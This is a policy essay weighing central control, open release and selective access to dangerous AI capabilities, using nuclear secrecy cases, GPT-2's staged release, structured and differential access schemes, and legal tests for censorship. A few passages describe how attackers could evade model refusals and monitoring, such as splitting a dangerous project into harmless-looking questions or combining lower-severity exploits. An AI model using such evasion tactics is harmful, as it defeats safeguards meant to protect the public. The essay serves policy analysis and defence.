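Some people who fear losing control of AI suspect that, in practice, humanity must either build machines with human-like general intelligence about as fast as possible and hope for the best, or decide never to build them. They don't call a middle course logically impossible, but they say nobody has explained who would hold back the dangerous systems year after year, as the temptation to build them grew, or how to do so without turning the public against AI altogether. They also fear that politics can only raise or lower concern about AI, not direct it at the dangerous systems.

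That argument is about which systems people build. Extending it to who may use them requires several premises that are true of only some dangers.

One assumption behind the case for central control is that AI's dangers can't be separated from its benefits. This is plausible for a machine that might escape its owners' control, but less so for the React exploit, where the model refused to write the attack and still offered a scanner for affected versions.

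Another is that delay has no value. If a defence is coming, such as a software repair that will reach most machines within weeks, withholding the exploit until then achieves nearly everything anyone could want from a restriction. Bostrom accepts that even a month can matter. But if defending against a weapon always remains harder than attacking with it, delay only postpones the disaster.

The argument also assumes that limited controls cannot stay limited. In *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, an essay from late 2023, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues that if the government lets regulated companies sell closed models, it must stop other people from publishing equivalent ones, or the regulation is pointless. It must then decide who may buy faster chips, and after that who may see new algorithms. There is some evidence of this pressure in the United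 States, where Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials considered extending their vetting of advanced models to open-weight ones, which had been exempt. But controls can also loosen, as the encryption controls of the 1990s did when the government relaxed them because they had stopped working.

The remaining premise is that a single leak is fatal. Where that is true, selective restriction and central control both face a serious problem. A world regime would have to be almost perfectly reliable in every country, and Bostrom says that for a sufficiently deadly biological discovery, it would be unacceptable for even one state to opt out. Anyone who rejects selective restriction because it would leak therefore has to explain how nearly 200 governments would prevent leaks more reliably.

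### The secret of the hydrogen bomb

Supporters of control often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess more than 80 years after the first explosion. Governments normally have to decide to classify a piece of information, but the United States has treated nuclear weapons knowledge differently since 1946. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act, certain facts about these weapons are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, even a private citizen with no access to government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the paper adds that the rules may well cover AI models. In a looser parallel, the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, VandeHei (2026) reported in December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

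The rule's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and written an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and kept the public out of the debate. They asked the Department of Energy to check the draft's technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

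In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb, the first order of its kind in American history that he knew of. Only five countries had the weapon, and Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding dead ends. He did not believe it was a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He based his decision on a "disparity of risk". A wrongful ban would damage press freedom, which a later court could restore, whereas wrongful publication could contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy.

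The order lasted about half a year. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government may declare a private person's own reasoning secret.

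The suit probably drew far more attention to Morland's sketch than the magazine could have. It also showed on a small scale how secrecy removes checks on the people who enforce it. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the ban, his answer was classified and the defendants could not read it. Still, such cases don't show that secrecy always fails. Bostrom points out that a successful attempt to suppress a discovery would leave no public record, so the known cases are mostly failures.

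### Uranium did most of the work

In the 1960s the US government ran something close to an experiment on the value of nuclear secrets. As the National Security Archive (2025) recounts, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and later a third, to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions wouldn't give anything away. After three years they had designed a plutonium weapon that would have fitted in a truck, and an experienced designer told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The laboratory placed them in the top quarter of new American PhDs, but any country that wanted a bomb could have found three people as good.

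Producing the plutonium would have been harder. The project estimated that this would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year to run them. A facility of that size is also hard to hide.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which the State Department commissioned to work out how the world might control atomic energy, considered control feasible because nobody could make a nuclear explosive without uranium. It warned that the problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron had served. Bostrom's later example of glass and batteries imagines this harder case, in which common materials are enough to make a nuclear explosive.

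Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that access to written information rarely explains why a country succeeded or failed in getting the bomb, and that expense, treaties, allies and saboteurs explain much more. He thinks secrecy may have slowed some countries down and given diplomats more time, which would have been useful, though this is hard to prove. But he also mentions a kind of technology that consists entirely of written information, such as a computer virus, whose code is the finished weapon.

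The nuclear precedent is a poor guide to cyberattacks. It is a somewhat better guide to biological attacks, although the materials and skills they require are cheaper and far more common than plutonium plants.

Some supporters of control would restrict advanced computer chips the way governments restrict uranium, because training a leading model takes a great many chips. But uranium has few large-scale uses besides bombs and electricity, and a government can guard it without watching what people do with the electricity. Chips have far more uses, so an inspector checking a data centre for dangerous activity may have to examine what its customers are doing. Control over chips also matters less once a model exists. Most people could not afford the hardware to run a model the size of Mythos, as Lambert pointed out, but many criminal groups and any government could.

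### Rule that nobody could end

The main objection to central control is that it might bring permanent authoritarian rule, and Bostrom states much of this objection. Better surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. People who believe everything they do is recorded may become guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Bostrom even notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough.

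Warren's argument about the disparity of risk, which many supporters of control still rely on in some form, is that people can always overthrow a dictator but cannot bring back the dead. That was reasonable in 1979, when dictators needed soldiers and officials who might one day refuse to obey. People may not be able to overthrow a government whose AI watches every street and whose police are machines. If tyranny and catastrophe are both permanent, supporters of control cannot rely on permanence alone. They have to argue that catastrophe is more likely or worse than tyranny, and nobody has good figures for either.

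Bostrom has three replies. Designers could build a surveillance system so that several independent bodies must consent before it operates and each official sees only what the task requires. Even if some danger remained, it might be worth accepting in return for safety from mass destruction. And by building a careful system in calm times, a government could avoid building a much worse one in a panic. This last reply has some force, because people who had just lost a city would agree to almost anything. But a frightened government would already have the careful system and the power to remove its safeguards.

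The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, wants strong restrictions on which models developers may publish, comparable to those on nuclear details, but he also takes the problem of concentrated power seriously. He would begin by not building superhuman general AI at all, since whoever owned it could replace everyone else. For weaker systems, he proposes public or nonprofit developers, widely shared ownership, tiered access, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He thinks open models would do little to spread power, just as free operating systems did not end the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. These are sensible ideas, but a government could restrict publication next month and might take ten years to set up the institutions meant to make the restriction safe, leaving the gatekeepers' power unchecked until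 then.

### Wenger's alternative: everyone can see

Wenger accepts much of Bostrom's account of the problem but rejects restriction as the solution. Wenger argues that the ability to destroy will always grow faster than the ability to rebuild, so technological progress and privacy are incompatible in the long run. On this view, the choice is between a draconian state and a society in which most information about everyone is public by default. There, other people could easily discover someone making a biological weapon in the basement before that person released it. Wenger grew up in a small community where neighbours checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day, and takes this as evidence that people can watch over each other without a powerful state.

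Wenger's scheme is attractive because citizens would also watch the officers who watch them, which is at least some check on the officers. Bostrom's Panopticon, in which officers watch citizens, is closer to this than it looks. In a note, Bostrom imagines sending suspicious recordings, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if ten of them are worried.

Village-style openness is unlikely to work on a larger scale. A neighbour who notices closed curtains still cannot tell what a DNA sequence on a laptop is for, and Wenger expects well-behaved superintelligent AI to do much of the detecting. Police would still be needed to break down the basement door. Openness is also much riskier for a dissident or a member of an unpopular minority than for a rich man with lawyers, and villages are often intolerant. Wenger concedes that people would need far better protection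 from the consequences of disclosure, that the change would be very hard, and that some countries would choose the draconian state instead.

Wenger proposes much smaller steps for the short run. Developers would have to disclose what they trained a model on and what the training cost, and companies selling AI services, such as therapy, would have to disclose which model they used. Developers would also have to let outside programmers connect to their models, as a check on market power. The few organisations able to train much larger open models would agree to a temporary, voluntary pause. The disclosure rules would cost little and give no official the power to refuse anyone access. The pause was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because several Chinese companies release capable open-weight models and have commercial reasons to keep doing so.

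## The case for selective restriction

Supporters of selective restriction agree with Howard that whoever controls a general-purpose tool gains power over other people, and with Bostrom that a few kinds of knowledge could cause irreparable harm. But they argue that applying one rule to all requests and all users is wasteful. Most of what a model can tell people is harmless, a little is very dangerous, and people seek the dangerous part for very different reasons. A single rule either gives exploits to thieves or withholds them from engineers who need them to check repairs.

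Dangerous knowledge seems to account for only a small part of AI use. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers a deliberately crude system that makes users prove who they are before it answers any question about pathogens. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that this would affect 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average, and a virologist might run into the check all day.

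Whether it is worth checking who is asking depends on how much harm each attacker would do. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask for the same exploit. 990 are defenders who would each gain one unit of benefit, and 10 are attackers who would each do h units of harm. Answering everyone gives a net benefit of 990 − 10h, and refusing everyone gives zero. If the developer checks who people are and lets through 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, the net benefit is 891 − h. This is better than answering everyone if h is above 11, and better than refusing everyone if h is below 891.

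Checking who gets access is more trouble than it is worth when the possible harm is minor. For a pathogen that could kill millions, the harm from one attacker who passes the check outweighs everything defenders gain from access. Selective restriction suits the range of harms in between. That range narrows as the check gets less accurate, and disappears when attackers pass as often as defenders. This reasoning holds only if attackers can't get the same knowledge elsewhere.

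### GPT-2 in four instalments

OpenAI tried an early form of restriction in 2019. It had built GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and flood social media with abuse. So it released the model in stages, starting in February with the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

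*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each version before publishing a stronger one, and gave the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. Four outside research groups studied the risks, such as how terrorists might use the model and how easily its output fooled readers.

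OpenAI found little misuse. People on public forums discussed it but seemed to lack the skill to do much, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not see what governments were doing. This is weak evidence that the delay worked. Getting GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably still took a lot of human supervision, so there may have been little misuse to prevent.

Meanwhile students at two universities had reproduced the model. A student in Munich decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had already described the model, and motivated people could rebuild it. Staged release can also fail much faster. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion,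 on a hosted service before it published the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Using a model without possessing it

Toby Shevlane argues in *Structured Access* (2022) that OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had a more basic fault. A smaller model is worse at everything, so holding back the larger one limits good and bad uses alike. Microsoft researchers had tried a more precise restriction on a chatbot that often made offensive remarks, publishing the model without the final code it needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could do anything with the model, and the rest could not run it at all. Shevlane thinks this is typical of practical knowledge, because no amount of it is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

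Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI model without giving them the model file. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the model to get around those rules.

GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an online service in 2020, was an early example of selective restriction. The company allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It decided on the rest case by case.

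Many AI researchers disliked these experiments. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, attributes this partly to scientific habit. Researchers publish a model for the same reason a biologist shares a lab notebook, so that others can check the work. The habit makes sense for an experiment, but a published model can also be a working tool.

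### Giving defenders more

Structured access is mainly a way to prevent misuse. A developer could follow it perfectly and still leave defenders with nothing. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complains that developers often decide who may use a cyber capability by looking at how people could abuse it, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Its alternative, differential access, has three versions:

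- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer may publish the model, and should encourage defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or financial help.
- Manage Access is for medium risks. The best-prepared defenders might get a model with almost no safeguards. A second group could write a trial exploit but not plan a campaign against a named target, and the public would get neither ability.
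- Deny by Default is for the highest risks, such as a model that would let a small criminal gang attack like a state. Only a few defenders may use it, sometimes under supervision.

Even the last of these is meant to help defenders, because IAPS fears what it calls an "offensive overhang". A developer that refuses everyone is being cautious only if attackers can't get a similar ability another way. They may be able to steal the model, build their own or use an open one that is slightly behind, and they would then face defenders who have never had the chance to prepare.

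IAPS acknowledges that the argument has a drawback, because every defender with access becomes a target for thieves. Its four example schemes balance the two dangers differently.

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator | Promote Access | Many security start-ups and established suppliers | Building defensive products for power companies and other critical services |
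| B. Authorisation for researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted security researchers | Writing exploits to test software, under monitoring |
| C. Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of companies whose products protect or serve huge numbers of people | Finding and fixing flaws before they release software |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Almost nobody directly | Attacking other organisations' systems with their consent, and reporting the weaknesses |

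OpenAI's handling of the React exploit resembles scheme B, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to scheme C. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how Anthropic used the project to give selected companies Claude Mythos Preview before others had anything comparable.

Scheme D is the most unusual of the four because defenders never use the model themselves. IAPS proposes a six-step process for developers to choose an approach, and uses a hypothetical case to show how they might arrive at Scheme D.

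1. Assess the model's cyber capabilities. IAPS borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area counts. Suppose the model gets a 6 for breaking into networks.
2. Set a goal, such as finding the holes in a country's power grid before a hostile state does.
3. Choose the defenders, judging both how well they could use and guard the model and how much depends on them. The grid operator matters enormously but has a small security team.
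4. Settle on an approach. The operator could not keep such a model safe, so the developer denies it direct access and offers to run a simulated attack instead.
5. Work out the organisation. Someone has to pay for the exercise, agree who is liable if the lights go out, and decide how much of the attack to describe to the operator afterwards.
6. Put technical controls in place. A few cleared staff might run the model from secured terminals, log in with hardware keys and leave a record of everything they do.

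The operator learns where its weaknesses are without creating another copy of the model that could be stolen. But the operator has to let outsiders into its most sensitive systems, and the organisations that need the service most may be unable to afford it. If an intelligence agency ran the tests, the operator might wonder whether the agency would report everything it found. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows from at least 2012, and Microsoft didn't fix it until 2017.

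### Narrower access as capability rises

IAPS wrote for developers deciding what to do with their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a scheme for regulators that would cover all kinds of AI systems. Access would become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm. The scheme is meant to avoid both giving unrestricted access to every new capability and tightly restricting weak systems out of fear of the strongest ones.

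One proposal divides AI systems into three tiers. AI for Learning has deliberately limited capabilities, and anyone may download it or use it anonymously. AI for Exploration serves researchers and businesses, who have to register and identify themselves as the systems get stronger. Full-Scale Frontier AI is available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. Its developers keep the weights private and record all use.

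Four measures determine the tier: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system (D), and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (S). Each one points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest wins:

T = max{T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>}

A company therefore can't get a dangerous model into the first tier by calling it a teaching aid. Toh and Jain also express the breadth of access as a number X, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous download by anyone, and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B never rises as capability (C), autonomy (A) or consequences (D) increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety (S) improves. B reaches zero at a certain maximum capability, because they think nobody should build anything stronger.

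This notation fixes only the direction of the policy. Toh and Jain say their curves are illustrative, so two regulators could both follow the principle and set completely different limits. A more serious problem is that the tiers apply to whole systems. OpenAI let everyone use GPT‑5.5 and withheld the React exploit from people it had not vetted. Under the three tiers, a model that strong would probably be closed to the general public, even for harmless tasks such as help with a tax return. Assigning tiers by the highest score has a similar effect, since an assistant that runs for days with authority to book travel could land in the strictest tier for its autonomy alone. The result is much less selective than the principle suggests, and rather like the society Howard fears, in which ordinary people get the "safe" version.

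### If the capability leaks anyway

Supporters of open access object that restriction prevents no harm once an equivalent model is available for download. If the ten attackers among the 1,000 people who asked for the exploit can get it elsewhere, they do 10h units of harm whatever the developer decides. Answering everyone then yields a net benefit of 990 − 10h and checking yields 891 − 10h, so the check only turns away 99 defenders.

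Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why this should keep happening. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability drops quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls meant to last forever would become more invasive and less effective.

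Toner agrees with the objection up to this point, but complains that many supporters of open access stop there, as though showing that restriction fails had removed the danger. Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping water companies rebuild their defences or by stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. A modest delay in open release lengthens the buffer, as does better forecasting, which lets preparation start before any model has the dangerous ability. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that threat had already begun.

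This is a good answer to the leak objection, and it changes the purpose of selective restriction to delaying access until repairs are finished. A restriction that holds for six months has not failed if the repairs take five. Toh and Jain make a similar but weaker claim, that tiers would not stop the strongest systems from spreading but would make their spread rarer and more expensive.

The answer depends on people using the time that restriction provides. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, which appeared after Anthropic restricted Mythos, argues that the US government and AI companies are putting resources into keeping people out while underfunding lasting defences. Toner also admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much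 better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

### When the exceptions multiply

The opposite worry is that the middle course will turn into central control. *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by Anton Leicht, describes how this could happen without anyone wanting it. A developer sensibly gives a dangerous model to defenders first. Government officials notice that this serves national security and make it a rule. Intelligence agencies then ask to see new models before anyone else, partly to exploit the flaws a model finds before the owners of the affected systems repair them. Once officials have the power to approve access, they find other uses for it, such as pressuring a foreign government in a trade dispute.

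Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. They want to stop rivals from training cheap imitations on their models' answers, so they check customers more strictly. They are short of chips too, which makes each new customer expensive to serve. Leicht expects that only companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists will get unrestricted access. A month after the essay appeared, the US government banned foreign users from Anthropic's best models.

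Some supporters of differential access want the government to step in. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo for IAPS, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for a federal strategy. A task force that includes the intelligence agencies would identify where better access could help, and two White House offices would use its findings to negotiate agreements with developers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want to get better tools to public agencies and critical services. They do not ask officials to refuse anyone access, but a government that negotiates these agreements would be well placed to do so.

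Shevlane answers the charge that restriction concentrates power by arguing that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say over how others use it. The weak also don't always benefit from a tool that anyone can have. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee can't turn an AI surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane adds that developers could use structured access to keep AI from repressive governments. Shevlane's argument is a fair criticism of the idea that open release automatically spreads power, but it does little to justify the gatekeepers. In Leicht's story, the government that might abuse AI also decides who gets it. Shevlane accepts that developers need outside rules, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set them.

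Supporters can also reply that the justification for a narrow restriction expires. If officials withhold an ability because attackers don't have it yet, they need a new reason to keep withholding it once attackers do. But Leicht describes a pipeline in which each new generation of models enters restricted access at about the time the previous one leaves it, so the public could remain one generation behind permanently even if every restriction were temporary.

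Leicht proposes removing the reasons for restriction. A strong new model would alarm people less if software were harder to break into and laboratories screened orders for dangerous biological materials. More data centres would ease the shortage of chips, and allied countries could offer American companies cheap energy in exchange for guaranteed access. These measures would take years, however, and the controls are already in place.

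### What supporters disagree about

One dispute among supporters is whether anyone outside the company should hold the weights of a risky model. Özcan and colleagues would let credentialed researchers download one if it had clear scientific benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a "yellow zone" for models whose risks are tolerable only with safeguards, where it allows gated access, staged release and hosted services. Shevlane's reasoning counts against downloads, since a recipient can pass on the file and the developer can't see what anyone does with it. For a model that would be dangerous if it leaked, Shevlane has the better argument, because every laboratory with a copy, however honest, is another place it could be stolen from.

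Another dispute is whether selective restriction should only extend access or also remove some that people already have. A developer can offer identity checks only to people it would otherwise have refused, which gives them an option and takes nothing from anyone else. Or it can begin refusing ambiguous questions that it used to answer, unless people prove who they are. Wybitul thinks the second policy is justified in pathogen biology, where an attacker might break a forbidden request into a series of innocent-looking ones. A student who could ask freely last year would then have to produce identification.

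The proposals also differ on how long restrictions should last. Toner expects any limit on a fixed level of ability to be temporary. IAPS would revise its tiers continually and give more defenders access as owners repair their systems. Toh and Jain describe permanent institutions, in which national bodies assign systems to tiers and an international body sets the standards.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt doubt that access is the main problem. They report that running Mythos costs about 25 times as much as running smaller models, and that many defenders lack the staff to use it. Finding more flaws can even help attackers if defenders can't fix them. A hospital that needs its computers running all day can't shut them down to install every repair, so it may benefit more from good advice about which flaws to fix first than from a stronger model that finds more of them.

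## What a policy must achieve to avoid both failures

A restriction can fail by withholding something attackers already have, by keeping out defenders along with attackers, or by stopping attackers while giving officials a power nobody can check. Each of the eleven tests below detects one kind of failure. Five guard against chaos and six against tyranny. The figures in the examples are invented to show how the measures work.

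### Five tests against chaos

| Test | Measure | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | How much more often people succeed with the restricted model than with the best unrestricted tools | Novices' success rises from 10% to 40% | A model refuses to write an exploit that has been public for five months |
| Screening | Share of determined attackers who eventually get access | 1% in a year | 5% per application, with unlimited applications |
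| Duration | Time until attackers can get the capability elsewhere, minus the time defenders need to prepare | Six months' lead, three months to install repairs | Six months' lead, ten years to replace hospital scanners |
| Defenders first | Share of the public that relies on systems whose defenders used the capability before attackers had it | The makers of the main operating systems fix their flaws first | 500 firms have accounts, but nobody who maintains water systems does |
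| Leak | Worst plausible harm from one leak, and whether people could repair it | Owners rebuild their servers within weeks | Someone starts a pandemic for which no vaccine exists |

The uplift test compares the restricted model with the best unrestricted tools, not just the internet, because the concern is marginal risk. A policy that fails this test has little to recommend it, even if it does well on the others.

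Screening is easy to overestimate because attackers can try again. If each false identity has a 5% chance of acceptance, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of getting in. A developer can measure the acceptance rate by paying testers to pose as defenders. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The danger from a pathogen might require a rate below 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 attempts, all failing, to show with the same confidence. Real attackers may also be better at passing the screening than the testers.

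When a leak would be ruinous, the policy needs a second barrier behind the first. If 1% of attackers can get past the access check and 5% can get past a DNA company's screening, only one in 2,000 can get past both, provided the two barriers fail independently. But a well-funded group using a real laboratory as a front would probably get past both.

### What courts ask of a censor

The tests against tyranny borrow from lawyers, who have spent much longer than AI companies thinking about how to limit people who restrict others.

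Human rights lawyers use a principle called proportionality to judge whether a government may limit a right. The UN's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, gives a three-part version. A restriction must be suitable, meaning it can achieve its protective purpose. It must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would achieve the same result. And it must be balanced, meaning its burden is in proportion to the interest it protects. A rule against all questions about viruses might be suitable for preventing biological attacks, but it isn't necessary if refusing help with a few dozen laboratory procedures would work as well.

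Taking these steps in order keeps a government from using the size of the threat to justify a useless measure. The balancing step is the weakest because it has no unit of measurement, and a judge who is frightened enough of a pandemic could approve almost anything. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), on freedom of expression, does set one limit: governments should not generally apply secrecy laws to information about scientific progress.

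American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* traces this suspicion to an English system, abandoned in 1695, under which nobody could print anything without approval from the state or church. The leading national security case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of its Vietnam policy and lost by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something like endangering a troopship at sea.

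Hardly any restriction on AI could meet Brennan's standard, since an exploit does no harm until somebody chooses to run it. But a model's refusal restricts people less than an order against a newspaper does, because they are still free to write and publish the exploit themselves. The case for borrowing the procedures that courts impose on censors is stronger.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, though Maryland admitted that they would have approved it. The Court set three conditions for film censorship: the censor must prove that the film lacks constitutional protection, the censor must license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and a judge must promptly make a final decision. In the only Maryland appeal whose length was on record,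 the film's distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one. In 1968 the Court rejected an ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge.

The justices wrote that "the censor's business is to censor", and noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. There were only three such cases, and exhibitors presumably appealed only when they had a strong one. Still, the staff of an AI company are in a similar position, because their employer will blame them for admitting an attacker but may never hear about the honest researcher they turned away.

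Due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away their liberty or property, is more flexible. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped his disability payments. The Court disagreed. It weighed how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much extra safeguards would help, and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

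As a rough estimate, suppose a wrongful refusal costs a security researcher $20,000, a company wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants, and appeals would correct half of these mistakes. Offering appeals would then save 0.1 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $1,000, per honest applicant. This is worth doing if it costs less than that, including the harm done by any attackers who win their appeals. A hospital in the middle of a cyberattack stands to lose far more than $20,000 and needs an answer the same day.

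### Six tests against tyranny

These constitutional rules bind governments but generally leave private companies free to refuse anyone they like. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* observes that private services set conditions that would seem draconian coming from a state, and that liberal societies rely on competition between such services. Competition protects applicants who can go elsewhere, but when only one or two companies offer a capability, they need limits closer to those on a government.

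| Test | Measure | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Share of blocked requests that outside reviewers think the published rule does not cover | 3% | The rule bans "harmful technical content", and reviewers can't agree what that covers |
| Consistency | Gap in approval rates between applications that differ only in something irrelevant | 80% and 79% | 80% for citizens, 40% for equally qualified foreigners |
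| Appeal | Days until someone independent decides, and share of refusals overturned | A written reason in two days and a ruling in ten | The staff who refused the request also hear the complaint |
| Gatekeeper | How much of the capability an applicant loses if one body refuses | Another company makes its own decision | Every company uses the same secret blacklist |
| Monitoring | Whose requests staff can read, for how long and for what purposes | Exploit requests only, for 90 days, to investigate misuse | All conversations, indefinitely, for any official who asks |
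| Expiry | Time until the restriction ends if nobody renews it | One year | It lasts until a minister lifts it |

The scope and consistency tests reflect a distinction in American licensing law. According to Justia, judges have struck down many rules that let an official decide freely who could hold a meeting or hand out leaflets, but they are more lenient when the official only checks neutral criteria. An outsider can check a criterion such as "has reported at least three software flaws", whereas "is trustworthy" leaves the decision to the official's personal judgment.

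A company whose refusals are overturned in every appeal is refusing too readily, but when none are overturned, the company may have excellent staff or an appeals panel that defers to it. Only an outsider who rereads a sample of the cases could tell which.

### Where the tests conflict

Monitoring helps a developer catch attackers whom screening missed, but most of the people monitored are innocent. Suppose a million people use a model, 100 of them are attackers, and a detector flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If the developer monitors only the 10,000 users of a trusted-access programme, and 20 of them are attackers, the same detector flags 18 attackers and about ten innocent people. So it makes sense to monitor most closely where the model refuses least. But an attacker who breaks a dangerous project into harmless-looking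 questions for the ordinary model is then more likely to escape notice.

Publishing a rule helps attackers get around it. If a model refuses exploits only for flaws with a severity score above 9, an attacker can ask for exploits for two flaws rated 8 and combine them. But secret rules make abuse hard to detect, and even judges struggle with them. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White objected that a ruling for the government would give other courts little guidance, because the documents justifying it would stay sealed. Tax authorities have a reasonable compromise. They publish the rules but not how they choose whom to audit. A developer could likewise publish what it refuses and how often it errs, but show how its classifier works only to outside inspectors.

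Adding gatekeepers reduces the power of each one but gives an attacker more chances to get in. If ten companies each wrongly admit 2% of attackers, and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who applies to all ten has an 18% chance of being admitted by at least one. If one company admits 30%, attackers will go there, and the strictness of the other nine hardly matters. Requiring several bodies to agree keeps out more attackers but also rejects more honest applicants. If three bodies each independently approve 90% of honest applicants, only about 73% get through, and any one of the three can shut out a critic. The least bad arrangement is probably a public minimum standard that several companies apply separately, although whoever writes the standard also becomes a gatekeeper.

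Expiry dates are risky when a leak would be disastrous. If a restriction on pathogen design lapses because a parliament is deadlocked, a developer might publish a model that nobody can withdraw, and a vote to renew it the following week would come too late. A short automatic extension would prevent that, but the law would have to limit it to one.

### An invented policy, test by test

Suppose a country's three AI companies all have models that can turn a newly published software patch into an exploit. Parliament forbids them from supplying such an exploit to anyone except vetted defenders for 60 days after the patch comes out.

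The law passes the uplift test. In a trial, moderately skilled intruders produce working exploits for 45% of recent flaws with the restricted models and 15% with the best open one. The law also does fairly well on screening, since testers with false credentials get in on 6 of 300 attempts (2%) and each employer may apply only once a year. The result on duration is mixed. Forecasters expect an equally capable open model in eight months. A typical repair reaches office computers within 45 days but takes two years to reach hospital scanners, so the law only postpones the danger to the scanners.

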